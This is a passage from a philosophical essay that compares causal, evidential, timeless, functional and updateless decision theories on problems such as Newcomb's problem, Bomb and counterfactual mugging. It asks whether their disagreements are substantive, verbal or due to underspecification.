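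That leaves the supposition rule. In a message in the comments under riceissa's post, Soares recalls that Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper partly because he didn't endorse its use of causal diagrams for impossible suppositions. Soares adds that he had tried to keep the formal statement general enough to allow Dai's approach. Dai replies that conditioning seems simpler to him and that he knows of no compelling argument for the alternative. So FDT and UDT are different theories if each includes its inventors' preferred supposition rule, but this difference disappears if FDT's formula may be read in Dai's way.

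### What the algorithms add

Yudkowsky argues that the split between CDT and EDT "goes deeper than a verbal disagreement" because the two camps use different algorithms. But different algorithms wouldn't make the disagreement substantive if they always selected the same act. Two programs can sort a list of names by different methods and always return the same list, but that wouldn't mean they use different definitions of alphabetical order.

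Still, the algorithms are more informative than a list of verdicts, because one can use them to work out what an agent will do in a new problem. In an example from Yudkowsky, an accurate predictor usually fills the opaque box before the agent chooses, but 10% of the time waits until afterwards. A CDT agent who doesn't know which case she is in takes one box, because a 10% chance of causing a million dollars to appear is worth $100,000 to her. The predictor foresees this, so the agent always gets the million.

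Before the predictor has done anything, a friend offers to tell the CDT agent which case it is. Nine times out of ten, the agent will hear that the predictor is going to fill the box first. She will then take both boxes, as the predictor foresees, and get $1,000. Accepting the offer is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900, compared with $1,000,000 for staying ignorant, so she should be willing to pay up to $899,100 to keep her friend quiet. A TDT agent takes one box whatever she hears, so she has no reason to pay anything.

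Yudkowsky regards this as a terrible sign for CDT. A causal decision theorist can answer that the information hurts her only because the predictor reacts to its effect on her. Either way, the two agents disagree about whether to listen to a friend and how many boxes to take. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, Yudkowsky says that the different ways of calculating an expectation also affect real decisions, such as whether to vote and whether to accept a poor offer in a negotiation.

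### Whether any observation could settle the dispute

Yudkowsky says he can't claim to have shown that CDT is irrational. He claims instead that a CDT agent who faces a problem like Newcomb's will wish she had a different way of deciding. Running Newcomb's problem a thousand times wouldn't settle whether CDT is irrational, because causal decision theorists already expect one-boxers to leave with more money.

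He quotes a dialogue by Joyce that makes their position clear. Rachel, a causal decision theorist, has taken the $1,000. Irene, who refused it and is now rich, asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says she does, but explains that she is wishing for the options Irene had, not approving of what Irene chose. Irene's wealth doesn't prove Rachel wrong, because Rachel never claimed that rational people always end up richer.

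The dispute might seem empty. Yudkowsky considers a similar charge using the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Once we know that the tree made the air vibrate and that nobody had the experience of hearing it, no testable question remains, and people who go on arguing are arguing about the word "sound".

The word "rational" might seem to work the same way. Two people can agree that CDT recommends taking both boxes, and that a CDT agent who foresaw the problem and cared only about the money would change herself into someone who takes one. Yet when they face the boxes, one may take both and the other only one. Yudkowsky points out that they act differently even if they share every belief about the boxes.

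This seems right as an answer to the charge that the dispute is about a word. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem can leave with very different sums, while a disagreement about whether an unheard falling tree makes a sound doesn't have to change what anyone does. Advice can have content without being testable. No experiment refutes a bread recipe, for example, but leaving out the yeast makes a different loaf. This answer doesn't show that one of the theories is correct, and someone could accept it while doubting that there is any fact about which to follow.

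Observation is relevant to the theories if one treats them as descriptions of how people choose. Yudkowsky tried this informally with a problem he calls Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas without knowing which. The first causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who now eats vanilla receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who picked each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

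For an EDT agent, chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. CDT and TDT agents eat vanilla because neither their act nor the output of their decision algorithm affects which soda they drank.

Yudkowsky put this problem and Newcomb's problem to four friends who hadn't heard of either. One took both boxes and chose vanilla, as a CDT agent would. The other three took one box and chose vanilla, though one of them said chocolate at first. Taking one box and choosing vanilla fits TDT but not CDT or the simple form of EDT. Four friends of the theory's inventor tell us little about people in general, but because the theories recommend different choices, a larger survey could count how many people choose as each one recommends.

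### Whether each theory gets its own problem

The verdicts might differ only because people describe the problem differently for each theory, in which case the theories needn't disagree. Demski made this complaint about many comparisons of CDT with EDT. Commenting on riceissa's post, he adds that one can state a decision problem as a game, a causal diagram, a computer program or a logical theory, and that names such as "CDT" and "FDT" don't specify which.

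But the three rows of figures for the matched predictors all come from one diagram with one set of probabilities. The agents agree about the gene, the simulation and the record of past choices, and they differ only in what they do with the diagram. Yudkowsky likewise says that a person can use his diagrams to analyse these problems without accepting TDT. A causal decision theorist could draw the output node and its arrow to the simulation, and then perform surgery on the act.

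The theories are also definite enough to program in simple cases. In the comments on riceissa's post, Alex Flint reports that he has implemented CDT, EDT and a form of FDT, with a core of about 45 lines of code for all three. His program can't yet represent an observation, so it can't run Parfit's hitchhiker or other problems that depend on updating.

The objection is stronger when theorists disagree about the diagram. For example, Kosoy's learning agent comes to represent taking one box as a cause of the money. A CDT agent with that model would take one box too, so part of her disagreement with a TDT agent in Newcomb's problem could be about what causes what.

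Changing the model of the problem wouldn't remove the disagreement between TDT and FDT over counterfactual mugging. Agents following the two theories can agree about the coin, the predictor, the stakes and everything that depends on their outputs. But before choosing, the TDT agent sets aside the worlds in which the coin landed heads, and the FDT agent doesn't.

### Theories that agree for different reasons

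Comparing verdicts might also miss real differences, because two theories can recommend the same act for different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin, EDT and FDT agents both cooperate. The EDT agent cooperates because doing so would be good news about her twin, while the FDT agent cooperates because the reasoning she is about to finish is also her twin's. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the FDT agent's method is more like CDT's than like EDT's.

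Changing the problem usually reveals such a difference. Suppose a stranger replaces the twin, and the stranger's choices match the agent's only because both carry a gene that influences them without their noticing. The EDT agent still cooperates, because her cooperation is still evidence that the other player will cooperate. The FDT agent now defects, because the stranger isn't using the same reasoning as she is.

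Theories can also agree about an act and disagree about how much it is worth. Yudkowsky argues that even a dependence of 0.0001 on the agent's disposition makes CDT's calculations slightly wrong, and that the error will affect choices about how much to spend or where to set a cutoff. Suppose the dependence in Newcomb's problem is 0.0005, half the level at which a TDT agent would switch to one box. CDT and TDT agents both take two boxes. But the CDT agent thinks this is better than taking one by $1,000, and the TDT agent thinks it is better by only $500, because she also counts a 0.0005 chance of losing $1 million. If someone charges $700 for access to the transparent box, the CDT agent pays and the TDT agent takes only the opaque box.

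Two theories might give the same verdict in every possible problem. FDT and a version of UDT that uses surgery may be such a pair, since the main remaining difference that riceissa finds is that FDT's formal statement uses diagrams and UDT's doesn't. Different verdicts are enough to show that two theories differ, but theories with the same verdicts could still differ about why an act is rational. Similarly, two people can agree about which promises to keep, one because she thinks God commands it and the other because she values trust.

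## The view that the theories answer different questions

Several writers think that much of the dispute between causal decision theorists and supporters of the newer theories arises because the two sides are answering different questions. These writers accept that the theories give different verdicts, but they think the verdicts need not conflict, because one side is usually discussing which act is best now, while the other is discussing which disposition or policy is best to have, or which agent to build.

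### One causal theorist, several answers

Suppose a causal decision theorist learns on Monday that she will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. The predictor will study her on Tuesday and make a forecast that is 99% likely to be right. On Monday, someone offers her a device that will force her to take only the opaque box. Like the binding that Spohn endorses, the device would cause a favourable forecast, so under CDT she should pay up to $979,000 for it.

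On Wednesday she discovers that the device has a release catch, which neither she nor the predictor knew about. Opening it will let her take the extra $1,000 and can't change what is in the opaque box, so she should now pay up to $1,000 to open it. Her theory and her aims haven't changed, but on Monday she was choosing what she would be like on Wednesday, and now she is choosing which boxes to take.

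An engineer who follows CDT would reason the same way about a robot that will play for her. If the predictor will examine the finished robot, she should build one that takes one box.

Cole Wyeth names these subjects in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. An action theory is about choosing the best act. A policy theory is about how best to make decisions when the environment may read one's policy directly. An agent theory is about how best to physically build an agent, so it must also account for limited computing power. The best policy may be useless to an engineer if her robot needs an hour to work out its answer to an offer that lasts ten seconds.

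### Standards and methods

MacAskill makes a similar division in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness is the standard that makes an act right, and a decision procedure is a method for choosing acts. For example, a utilitarian may hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but still do more good by keeping her promises as a rule than by calculating the consequences each time.

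MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness for acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT by arguing that agents who follow it end up with more utility, which is a reason to adopt it as a procedure. MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT.

He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure, because which procedure works best depends on the world. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, for example, a parent would hope that her child followed a different procedure. Nobody could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so the best procedure for humans is probably a collection of rough rules.

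MacAskill's own proposal, which he calls global CDT, is to apply CDT's standard to everything one can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, since other people may notice what she is like and offer her more chances to cooperate. In such a case, he considers cooperating an irrational act that comes from a disposition that is rational to have, rather than an act that is both rational and irrational.

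This proposal affects his best-known objection to FDT, the Bomb case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, which the agent can see and which will burn her to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there after forecasting that the agent would take Right, and would have put nothing there after forecasting Left. The predictor's forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and no one will ever predict the agent's choices again.

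Before the forecast, the policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb has the higher expected utility, unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. Once the agent has seen the bomb, taking Left means certain death. FDT recommends Left, and CDT and EDT recommend Right.

Bomb is a serious objection to FDT if FDT is a criterion of rightness for acts. But if FDT is only a procedure, Bomb shows that a procedure which nearly always does well can occasionally end in disaster, and MacAskill accepts this about good dispositions in general. So he can't use Bomb as a counterexample and also maintain that FDT answers a different question from CDT. He says he couldn't tell from the paper which kind of theory Yudkowsky and Soares intended, and the paper does give him reason to be unsure.

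Demski, replying in the comments, accepts that the agent should take Left. He judges a policy by its expected utility before the agent observes anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also have in mind a reliable way to put agents into it. An agent who would take Left almost never sees a bomb, while one who would take Right almost always does.

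MacAskill had objected to this standard with an example. Someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. If she goes by her earlier probabilities, it seems she should choose avocado. Demski answers that the standard applies to policies. Say she was 70% confident of preferring avocado, and that her favourite is worth 1 to her and the other sandwich 0. Always choosing avocado was worth 0.7, but choosing whichever she turned out to prefer was worth 1. So if she goes by her earlier probabilities, she should choose hummus now that she has tasted both. In Bomb, unlike the sandwich case, what the agent would do after an observation affects how likely the agent is to make that observation.

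The objection that a theory answers a different question from CDT fits TDT less well than FDT. A TDT agent still chooses for the situation she is in, although Yudkowsky argued for TDT partly by asking which decision algorithm an agent would want to have. When she faces Newcomb's two boxes, a TDT theorist and a CDT theorist give her opposite advice about the same act.

### How much of the disagreement is semantic

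Christiano's claim that the dispute about updatelessness is largely semantic depends on how he classifies the theories in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*. He objects to placing CDT, EDT and UDT along a single line and prefers two axes, one from causal to evidential and the other from updating to updateless. He classifies Yudkowsky as causal and updateless.

Christiano's explanation is that the two communities have different projects. Many supporters of updateless theories came to the subject by asking how an AI system should make decisions. Christiano thinks that causal decision theorists would not recommend building a system that uses CDT, because doing so would have bad consequences. He says they would also agree that they should stop themselves from doing what CDT counts as right, if they could. The remaining disagreement is over which questions are interesting and how to use the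 word "right".

He illustrates the practical side with the example of keeping secrets. Someone deciding whether to reveal what a friend told her in confidence can consider the good that revealing it would do, and also that she would never have heard the secret if people had expected her to reveal it. A causal theorist who cares about her reputation and an updateless theorist may both keep quiet.

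Christiano allows that some of the disagreement is about facts. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the hitchhiker at the cash machine might exist only in the driver's imagination, in which case her choice will determine whether the driver stops. Suppose she gives this possibility a probability of s and values the rescue at $1,000,000. If she is imaginary, paying causes the rescue, and if she is real, paying loses $100. A CDT agent should pay if s is above about one in 10,000. But this argument works only if the imaginary hitchhiker cares what happens to the real one, and it doesn't apply when the driver can predict people without imagining them in such detail.

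Carlsmith, one of the philosophers in the exchange with MIRI, also suspects that some debates about updatelessness are verbal. He takes one box in Newcomb's problem and rejects CDT, but he isn't much interested in which choice is called "rational". He thinks two-boxing is rational in one sense and one-boxing in another, and that the word "winning" is ambiguous in the same way.

He is less relaxed about a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies of a computer program. Each copy can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They will certainly make the same choice, so each ends up with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. He thinks defecting would be crazy. He admits it is tempting to call CDT wrong here and then, when someone attacks one's own theory, to say that everyone may choose in their own way.

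### Commitment in place of rationality

A recent proposal is to use the word "rational" as causal theorists do and to describe FDT's supporters as studying commitment. When a blackmailer makes demands only of people he expects to pay, everyone agrees that the agent should commit in advance to refusing. The proposal generalises this by having the agent commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, even in situations she hasn't thought of.

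Someone who has made this commitment acts as an FDT agent would. She needn't believe that she controls the past or that her act is rational. If she takes Left in Bomb, she does it out of loyalty to a plan her earlier self had good reason to want.

This may make FDT's verdicts easier to understand, and it explains what FDT adds to TDT. In counterfactual mugging, a TDT agent who knows how the coin has landed refuses to pay, but she would pay if she had made the general commitment and kept it. Global CDT gives a weaker result. It favours becoming a person who pays if one can do so before the forecast, but it gives someone who first hears of the offer after the coin has landed no reason to pay.

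The proposal doesn't cover forecasts made before the agent commits herself. If a predictor studied her last year, committing today won't cause a better forecast, so a causal theorist has no reason to extend the commitment to that predictor. Its author replies that hardly anyone has yet been predicted precisely enough for this to matter. That is probably true, but the agent in Newcomb's problem has been predicted that precisely.

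The proposal also doesn't supply the supposition rule that TDT lacks. The agent would still need that rule to decide whether to commit to cooperating with a half-similar opponent. The author treats the missing rule as a separate question for decision theory.

### Three questions on one map

A more detailed version of Christiano's map separates three questions. One is how to score a gamble when its possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Another is which gamble goes with each option, which depends on the supposition rule. The last is how choices made at different times should fit together. The theories in this dispute give the following answers:

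| Theory | Scoring a gamble | What the agent supposes | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Expected utility | A different act, with its causes cut off | Update first |
| EDT | Expected utility | The news that she performs the act | Update first |
| TDT | Expected utility | A different output of her computation | Update first |
| FDT | Expected utility | A different output of her decision function | Don't update first |
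| UDT | Expected utility | A different output or policy, by surgery or conditioning | Don't update first |

TDT and FDT differ in the last column. CDT, EDT and TDT all evaluate the same choice at the same time, and differ only in what the agent supposes. The distinction between acts and policies can therefore explain much of the dispute over updating, but it can't explain why CDT and TDT disagree about Newcomb's problem.

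The last column leaves out some other ways of relating choices over time. For example, four hitchhikers might all prefer to keep their $100 once they are in town, but approach the choice differently. A naive agent plans to pay and then changes her mind. A sophisticated agent foresees that she will change her mind, so she signs her car over to the driver as security. A resolute agent pays because she planned to. An updateless agent pays even if she was unconscious when the driver found her and never made a plan, because paying is the best policy from a point of view that doesn't assume she was rescued.

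An agent's plan can also differ from her later choice when nobody is predicting anything. Suppose a cautious agent values a gamble at its worst payoff plus the possible gain over that payoff, with the gain multiplied by the square of its probability. A coin toss will pay her $13 on heads. On tails, she can take $5 or toss again, for $13 on heads and nothing on tails. Before the first toss, a plan to toss again gives her a 75% chance of $13 and is worth 0.75² × $13, or about $7.31. A plan to take the $5 is worth $5 + 0.5² × $8 = $7, so she plans to toss again. But after tails, the second toss is worth 0.5² × $13 = $3.25, so she prefers the $5.

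An agent who maximises expected utility wouldn't change her mind here, since the second toss is worth $6.50 to her both before and after the first one. So the way an agent scores gambles affects whether she needs a rule for sticking to her plans, which means one can't always answer the two questions separately, even though they are distinct.

### An argument against the reconciliation

Demski thinks that treating the theories as answers to different questions is too lenient on theories that update. His essay *Coherent Care* (2026) describes the simplest version of this view, in which updateless theories are about the best policy, CDT and EDT are about the best act, and their proponents need not disagree. He argues against views of this kind, which he attributes to MacAskill, Wyeth and Daniel Herrmann.

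Demski distinguishes three ways of understanding decision theory. On the advice stance, a theorist tells someone in a given state of mind what to do. On the design stance, she looks for a procedure that chooses well across many problems. On the naturalist stance, she tries to explain the agents that exist in the world. Demski regards these stances as three perspectives on one field, whereas Wyeth would split his three subjects into separate fields.

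Demski's argument from design begins with how an agent is put into a problem. Suppose that in the chewing-gum case, half of all people carry the gene and it has no effect on which decision theory they follow. In the general population, 90% of chewers carry the gene. But everyone who follows CDT chews, so among CDT agents only half of the chewers carry it. An agent who knows she follows CDT therefore can't apply the 90% figure to herself. Demski calls a problem miscalibrated for an agent when its probabilities don't match what would happen to agents like her. He thinks it is unfair to blame a theory for its verdict in such a case.

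In transparent Newcomb, by contrast, we can put any procedure into the problem, because the predictor fills the box according to what that procedure would do. If we judge procedures by their average results, those that leave the thousand do better, as in the earlier calculation. Demski concludes that the choice no longer depends on which question we ask.

Some readers of the LessWrong copy of *Coherent Care* were unconvinced by his examples. One had the opposite intuition about which problem is defective, since taking both boxes on seeing a million is inconsistent with a perfect predictor. Another noticed a slip in Demski's version, where the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, so an agent who finds it empty loses nothing by taking the small one. The best policy is therefore to take the small box only when the large one is empty.

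Demski acknowledges that the argument has limits. He describes a second standard of calibration that favours theories that update, and says he could come to think the two standards equally general. UDT also needs a set of prior probabilities that the problem doesn't supply, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's present state of mind. Lewis had already rejected a restriction like calibration because he thought a decision theory should also have advice for people who don't know themselves well.

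The naturalist argument is more direct. Demski thinks an agent is a collection of decisions that serve common purposes, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. An example of such a conflict is the causal theorist who would pay $979,000 for a device on Monday and $1,000 to escape it on Wednesday.

Even so, he leaves room for agents who update. In counterfactual mugging, an agent may care only about what happens in the world she turns out to be in, so her selves after heads and after tails have different goals. One gains $10,000 if the other pays $100, so no change makes both better off, and refusing to pay isn't a failure of coordination. Demski says this part of the theory is unfinished. If it succeeds, the argument about updating will depend partly on what agents value, and people can differ about that without either side being mistaken.

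A causal theorist can also reply that her two selves don't disagree about any fact. On Monday she knew that she would want to open the device on Wednesday, and she was right to want it closed. Such conflict is a disadvantage, and a designer should avoid it, but that doesn't show that leaving $1,000 behind is the better act once the forecast has been made.

### Whether any question is the right one

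The essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a fact about which theory is best. It lists eight things that "better" might mean. In one, a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, after the predictor has acted, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. In another, we compare people who actually take one box with people who actually take both, and the first group is richer. We could also compare agents who adopt different theories, or programmers who write different kinds of agent. Demons who punish a theory's followers could change the results of those comparisons.

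According to the essay, once we choose one of these meanings, the answer follows from the definition and there is nothing left to debate. The essay compares the search for the best decision theory to arguments about the best programming language, rather than to research on the structure of benzene.

The essay also describes a joke theory, Floating Decision Theory, which recommends that someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building should float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than hitting the ground, but it isn't an option. The author thinks Newcomb's problem contains a similar trick, because it treats the choice as free while assuming that the agent can only do what the predictor foresaw. A commenter replies that anyone who really could float should do so, and that the theory can't be faulted just because the option never arises. The reply is fair, but the author's point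 was that we need to say what an option is before we compare theories by their results.

Another commenter compares decision theory with the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then had several ways of classifying substances, each useful for some purpose, and might have concluded that none was best. The discovery of the elements gave them a far better classification. Decision theory might make similar progress, but such progress wouldn't show that CDT and TDT are now competing descriptions of some fact, as two accounts of benzene would be.

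### Banning the word "rational"

David Chalmers has proposed a test for verbal disputes. The parties give up the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they still disagree about something that was part of the original dispute, the dispute wasn't merely verbal. In decision theory, they have to give up "rational" and close substitutes such as "right", "best" and "winning".

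In Newcomb's problem, a CDT theorist and a TDT theorist can then agree about the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes when the contents are held fixed, and the value of a device fitted on Monday. They can even agree about what the agent's computation would have to output for the forecast to be different.

Now suppose a friend is standing in front of the boxes and asks the CDT theorist and the TDT theorist what to do. Both want her to have as much money as possible. The CDT theorist tells her to take both boxes, and the TDT theorist tells her to leave the transparent one. She can't follow both instructions, even though neither theorist has used a banned word.

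An anti-realist can answer that theorists who give different instructions don't disagree about anything, just as two diners don't disagree when they order different dishes. But the diners want different things, while the theorists want the same thing for the same person and accept the same facts about the boxes. They differ over which of those facts she should act on. Chalmers allowed that some concepts, probably including "ought", may be too basic to restate in other terms, so a dispute may be real even if it can't be stated without them. The test doesn't settle whether a further fact makes one instruction correct, which is a question about the nature of reasons.

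The result is different when the question is which agent to build, provided the predictor will examine the finished machine. Without the word "rational", the engineers only have to say which robot will end up with more money, and they all name the one that takes one box. Christiano is right that the apparent disagreement disappears in this case.

The disagreement returns if a prediction was made before the robot was designed, because building a robot is an act and the dispute about acts applies to it. Suppose the robot will face two predictors, each 99% accurate. One will scan the robot next week. The other has already simulated the engineer, including the robot she would decide to build, and has filled its box or left it empty accordingly. A CDT engineer builds a robot that takes one box from the first predictor and both from the second, because the robot's design can no longer affect what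 the second predictor did. A TDT engineer builds a robot that takes one box from each. The CDT engineer's robots average a total of $1,001,000 over the two games and the TDT engineer's average $1,980,000, but the CDT engineer regards the second predictor's box as already full or empty and sees no reason to give up $1,000.

The test also shows when the dispute over updating is verbal. In counterfactual mugging, one person may say that paying the $100 is irrational but that she has trained herself to pay, while another says that paying is rational. If both pay, they disagree only about the word "rational". If one keeps the money, they disagree about what to do after the coin has landed, and calling one theory an account of acts and the other an account of policies doesn't settle whether to pay.

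## Whether both complaints can be held at once

Two theories differ if they prescribe opposite actions in the same situation, but this test works only where both prescribe an action. A critic who calls TDT underspecified claims that it sometimes prescribes none. Whether the same critic can also call TDT an old theory under a new name depends on what it means for a theory to have a gap. None of the writers discussed so far defines this exactly, so the model below and the tests that use it are not theirs.

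### Theories with and without gaps

A decision theory can be treated as a function from a fully described problem to the set of options the theory permits. The description includes the available options, the agent's values, probabilities and observations, and how any predictor works. For Newcomb's problem, CDT returns "both boxes" and EDT returns "one box". If two options tie, the theory permits both.

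An underspecified theory is a set of such functions, one for each completion that fits what its author wrote, and at least two of them give different verdicts on some problem. The theory itself has a verdict on a problem only if all its completions give the same one. Philosophers often treat vague words this way. For example, a man two metres tall is definitely tall because he counts as tall wherever one might sensibly draw the line.

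A missing verdict is different from a tie. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, TDT permits both options if the linkage is exactly 0.2. If TDT could be completed with a linkage of either 0.1 or 0.6, it hasn't permitted both, because the first completion forbids cooperating and the second forbids defecting.

The theory must also have at least one possible completion. Schwarz says that FDT is "doomed" if supposing a mathematical falsehood works like a proof by contradiction. No completion could then meet the theory's own requirements. With no completions, it would be trivially true both that every completion recommends one box and that every completion recommends two. Such a theory would be inconsistent, which is a more serious fault than being underspecified.

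Requiring a full description to include the linkage would close TDT's gap, but only by making the user supply a number that the theory can't. The model therefore leaves linkage out of the description.

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski says that MIRI researchers meant "FDT" as an umbrella term and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. In the model, "FDT" would then be an intentional name for a set of completions. TDT is harder to defend this way, because Yudkowsky presented it as a single theory.

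### Testing each kind of sameness

Suppose someone claims that TDT permits the same options as EDT in every problem. If EDT has a verdict in every problem, then so does TDT, which means TDT has no gaps and its only completion is EDT. This is the only case where the two complaints contradict each other, and it also arises if TDT is equated with CDT or any other rival that is defined everywhere.

EDT also has gaps, but in different cases from TDT's. When an agent is certain that she will take the $5 bill, EDT has no verdict and TDT recommends the $10. When a predictor uses a rough psychological sketch and the stakes are $2,000 against $1,000, EDT recommends one box and TDT has no verdict.

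A critic could instead claim that the theories agree within a limited class of problems. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, begins with problems in which a predictor simulates the agent perfectly and she knows everything about the setup except whether she is the simulation. A commenter argues that CDT and FDT must make the same choice in these problems. For example, suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, and cares only about what the real player gets. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the million to be there. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. For a CDT agent, one-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

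Another comment under the same post complains that many interesting problems rely on a "spirit of FDT" that nobody has formalised well. One person could consistently make both comments, because the agreement with CDT concerns perfect simulations, while the missing formalisation matters for predictors that only roughly resemble the agent. The complaints would conflict only if the formalisation were also missing for the cases where the theories supposedly agree.

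Two theories can share a formula even if one of them is underspecified, just as two countries can both calculate tax as a rate multiplied by income even if one hasn't set its rate. Schwarz comes closest to making the two complaints in this form. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is a special case of CDT on one reading, which he goes on to reject, and he worries that they say too little about how probabilities change under their suppositions. These points fit together because, if the theories share Joyce's formula, whatever is distinctive about each must lie in its supposition rule, which is where Schwarz finds the gap.

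Yudkowsky emphasised how much TDT shares with CDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* he imagines an agent with one option worth 7 and another worth 6. The agent supposes that it picks the option worth 6. It knows that it maximises utility, so it infers that this option must be worth at least 7, which is false. Pearl's surgery on the causal graph prevents this inference by cutting the connection between the agent's reasons and its choice. Yudkowsky calls TDT a causality-based theory for this reason. But Pearl's method doesn't determine which other computations should change along with the agent's, and TDT, unlike CDT, needs a rule for that.

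Someone can consistently hold both complaints in this form, but the theories are the same only in a weak sense, since even the optimist who spends her savings on lottery tickets uses Joyce's formula.

Another way to group the theories together is to say that they all have the same gap, as Demski argues against MacAskill. He concedes that logical counterfactuals are a grave difficulty, one that would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. EDT must deal with agents that can prove what they will do, and CDT, he argued, must deal with counterfactuals about mathematics because physics is mathematics. A commenter answered that one can describe a physical system by rules for how its state changes, then ask what would follow if the state were suddenly different. That question has a definite answer even though the sudden change breaks a physical law. Demski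 agreed that his argument had been too quick and said he no longer endorsed it.

If every theory had the same gap, TDT would still be underspecified, but that would be no reason to prefer a rival. A shared gap wouldn't make the theories the same, either. Two theories can each have completions that disagree about the same problem, yet have no completion in common. For example, a causal decision theorist who can't decide what to say about determinism still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. And since the gaps in CDT, EDT and TDT mostly arise in different problems, the charge of underspecification still counts somewhat against TDT in particular.

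Demski has a milder version of this reply. Bayesians already accept that a problem doesn't determine an agent's probabilities, so perhaps they could accept that it doesn't determine her logical counterfactuals either. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. That seems right, particularly since evidence tends to bring people's probabilities together, and nothing comparable brings together their views about linkage.

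The strongest way to combine the complaints is to argue that TDT is incomplete as written and that every way of completing it produces a theory we already have. Bentham's Bulldog argues in roughly this way about FDT, which he thinks gives no answer without a rule for other algorithms and becomes updateless EDT if conditional probabilities supply that rule. For TDT, the corresponding result would be ordinary EDT. The combined argument is consistent, so its success depends on whether every completion matches a known theory.

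### How an unfinished theory can differ for certain

An underspecified theory still differs from a rival if every way of completing it gives a different answer from the rival's on one particular problem. Similarly, a notice that a museum closes "in the late afternoon" is vague, but it contradicts a notice that the museum closes at noon.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* distinguishes computational consequences from logical ones, a distinction that helps to build two completions of TDT. A choice has computational consequences for any program that runs the same subroutine as the agent. Its logical consequences also extend to programs that run a different subroutine but always get the same output from the same input.

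Imagine a strict completion that gives full linkage only to programs running the agent's own subroutine, and a linkage of 0.1 to anything that reasons somewhat like her. A loose completion gives full linkage to every program that always returns the same outputs, and 0.6 to rough resemblance. Both leave genes fixed. The numbers are invented, but nothing Yudkowsky wrote excludes either set. With $2,000 possibly in the opaque box and $1,000 in the transparent one, a TDT agent takes one box when the linkage is above 0.5:

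| How the predictor makes her forecast | TDT, strict | TDT, loose | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's own program | One box | One box | Both | One box |
| Runs a different program that always gives the same answer | Both | One box | Both | One box |
| Uses a rough psychological sketch, right 99% of the time | Both | One box | Both | One box |
| Reads a gene with effects the agent can't detect, right 99% of the time | Both | Both | Both | One box |

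The two completions disagree about the equivalent program and the psychological sketch, so TDT is underspecified in those cases. But both completions take one box against an exact simulation, whereas CDT takes two. Any other completion must take one box there too, because Yudkowsky says that the agent chooses for every instance and simulation of her computation. TDT therefore differs from CDT, even though nobody has fully specified it. The gene reader case shows in the same way that TDT differs from EDT.

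To show that a completion of TDT is an old theory, a critic needs one old theory that agrees with it in every row of the table, and neither CDT nor EDT does. The dilemma may be tempting because each completion agrees with either CDT or EDT in any given row, but that is bound to happen when there are only two options and CDT and EDT disagree about them. Conditioning on one's output does turn TDT into EDT, but it also makes the gene vary with the output, so it replaces TDT instead of completing it.

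A critic could also count Fisher's disposition-based theory or Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory, which Schwarz places in the same family as FDT, among the old theories. To restore the dilemma, she would have to show that they give the same answers as TDT's completions on each problem, including the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies.

The earlier reply to MacAskill's calculator example, that the predictor's machinery settles the interpretation, also applies to his claim that even an exact simulation runs the agent's algorithm only on some interpretations. If that claim were right, a completion of TDT could leave the simulation out, and it would no longer be certain that TDT differs from CDT.

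### A theory with no verdicts and bad ones

Some critics make a related pair of charges. Bentham's Bulldog opens his essay by saying that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that the recommendations it supposedly gives are very implausible. By the end he says there is literally no situation in which one can derive the correct answer from the theory, yet he also says that following FDT would require people to set themselves on fire.

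Taken literally, the two complaints can't both be true, since a function with no values has no wrong values. He makes a similar point against FDT's supporters: "If FDT says nothing, it can't get you the most utility." By the same reasoning, if FDT says nothing, it can't imply that anyone should burn to death.

One could defend him by reading the essay as posing a dilemma for FDT. Either the theory gives no verdicts, in which case it isn't much of a theory, or it gives verdicts and some of them are terrible. His word "supposedly" suggests that he had something like this in mind. The argument is valid, but a reader who accepts that FDT gives no verdicts can't then count terrible verdicts as further evidence against it.

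MacAskill faces a milder version of the same difficulty. He proposes global CDT as a way to capture the spirit of FDT, and denies that FDT gets more utility on any precise reading of that claim. Demski challenged him on this, puzzled that he could accept so much of FDT in one place and claim not to understand it in another. MacAskill could reply that he only needs to know what FDT recommends in the cases he discusses, the most important of which is Bomb.

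### What Bomb requires

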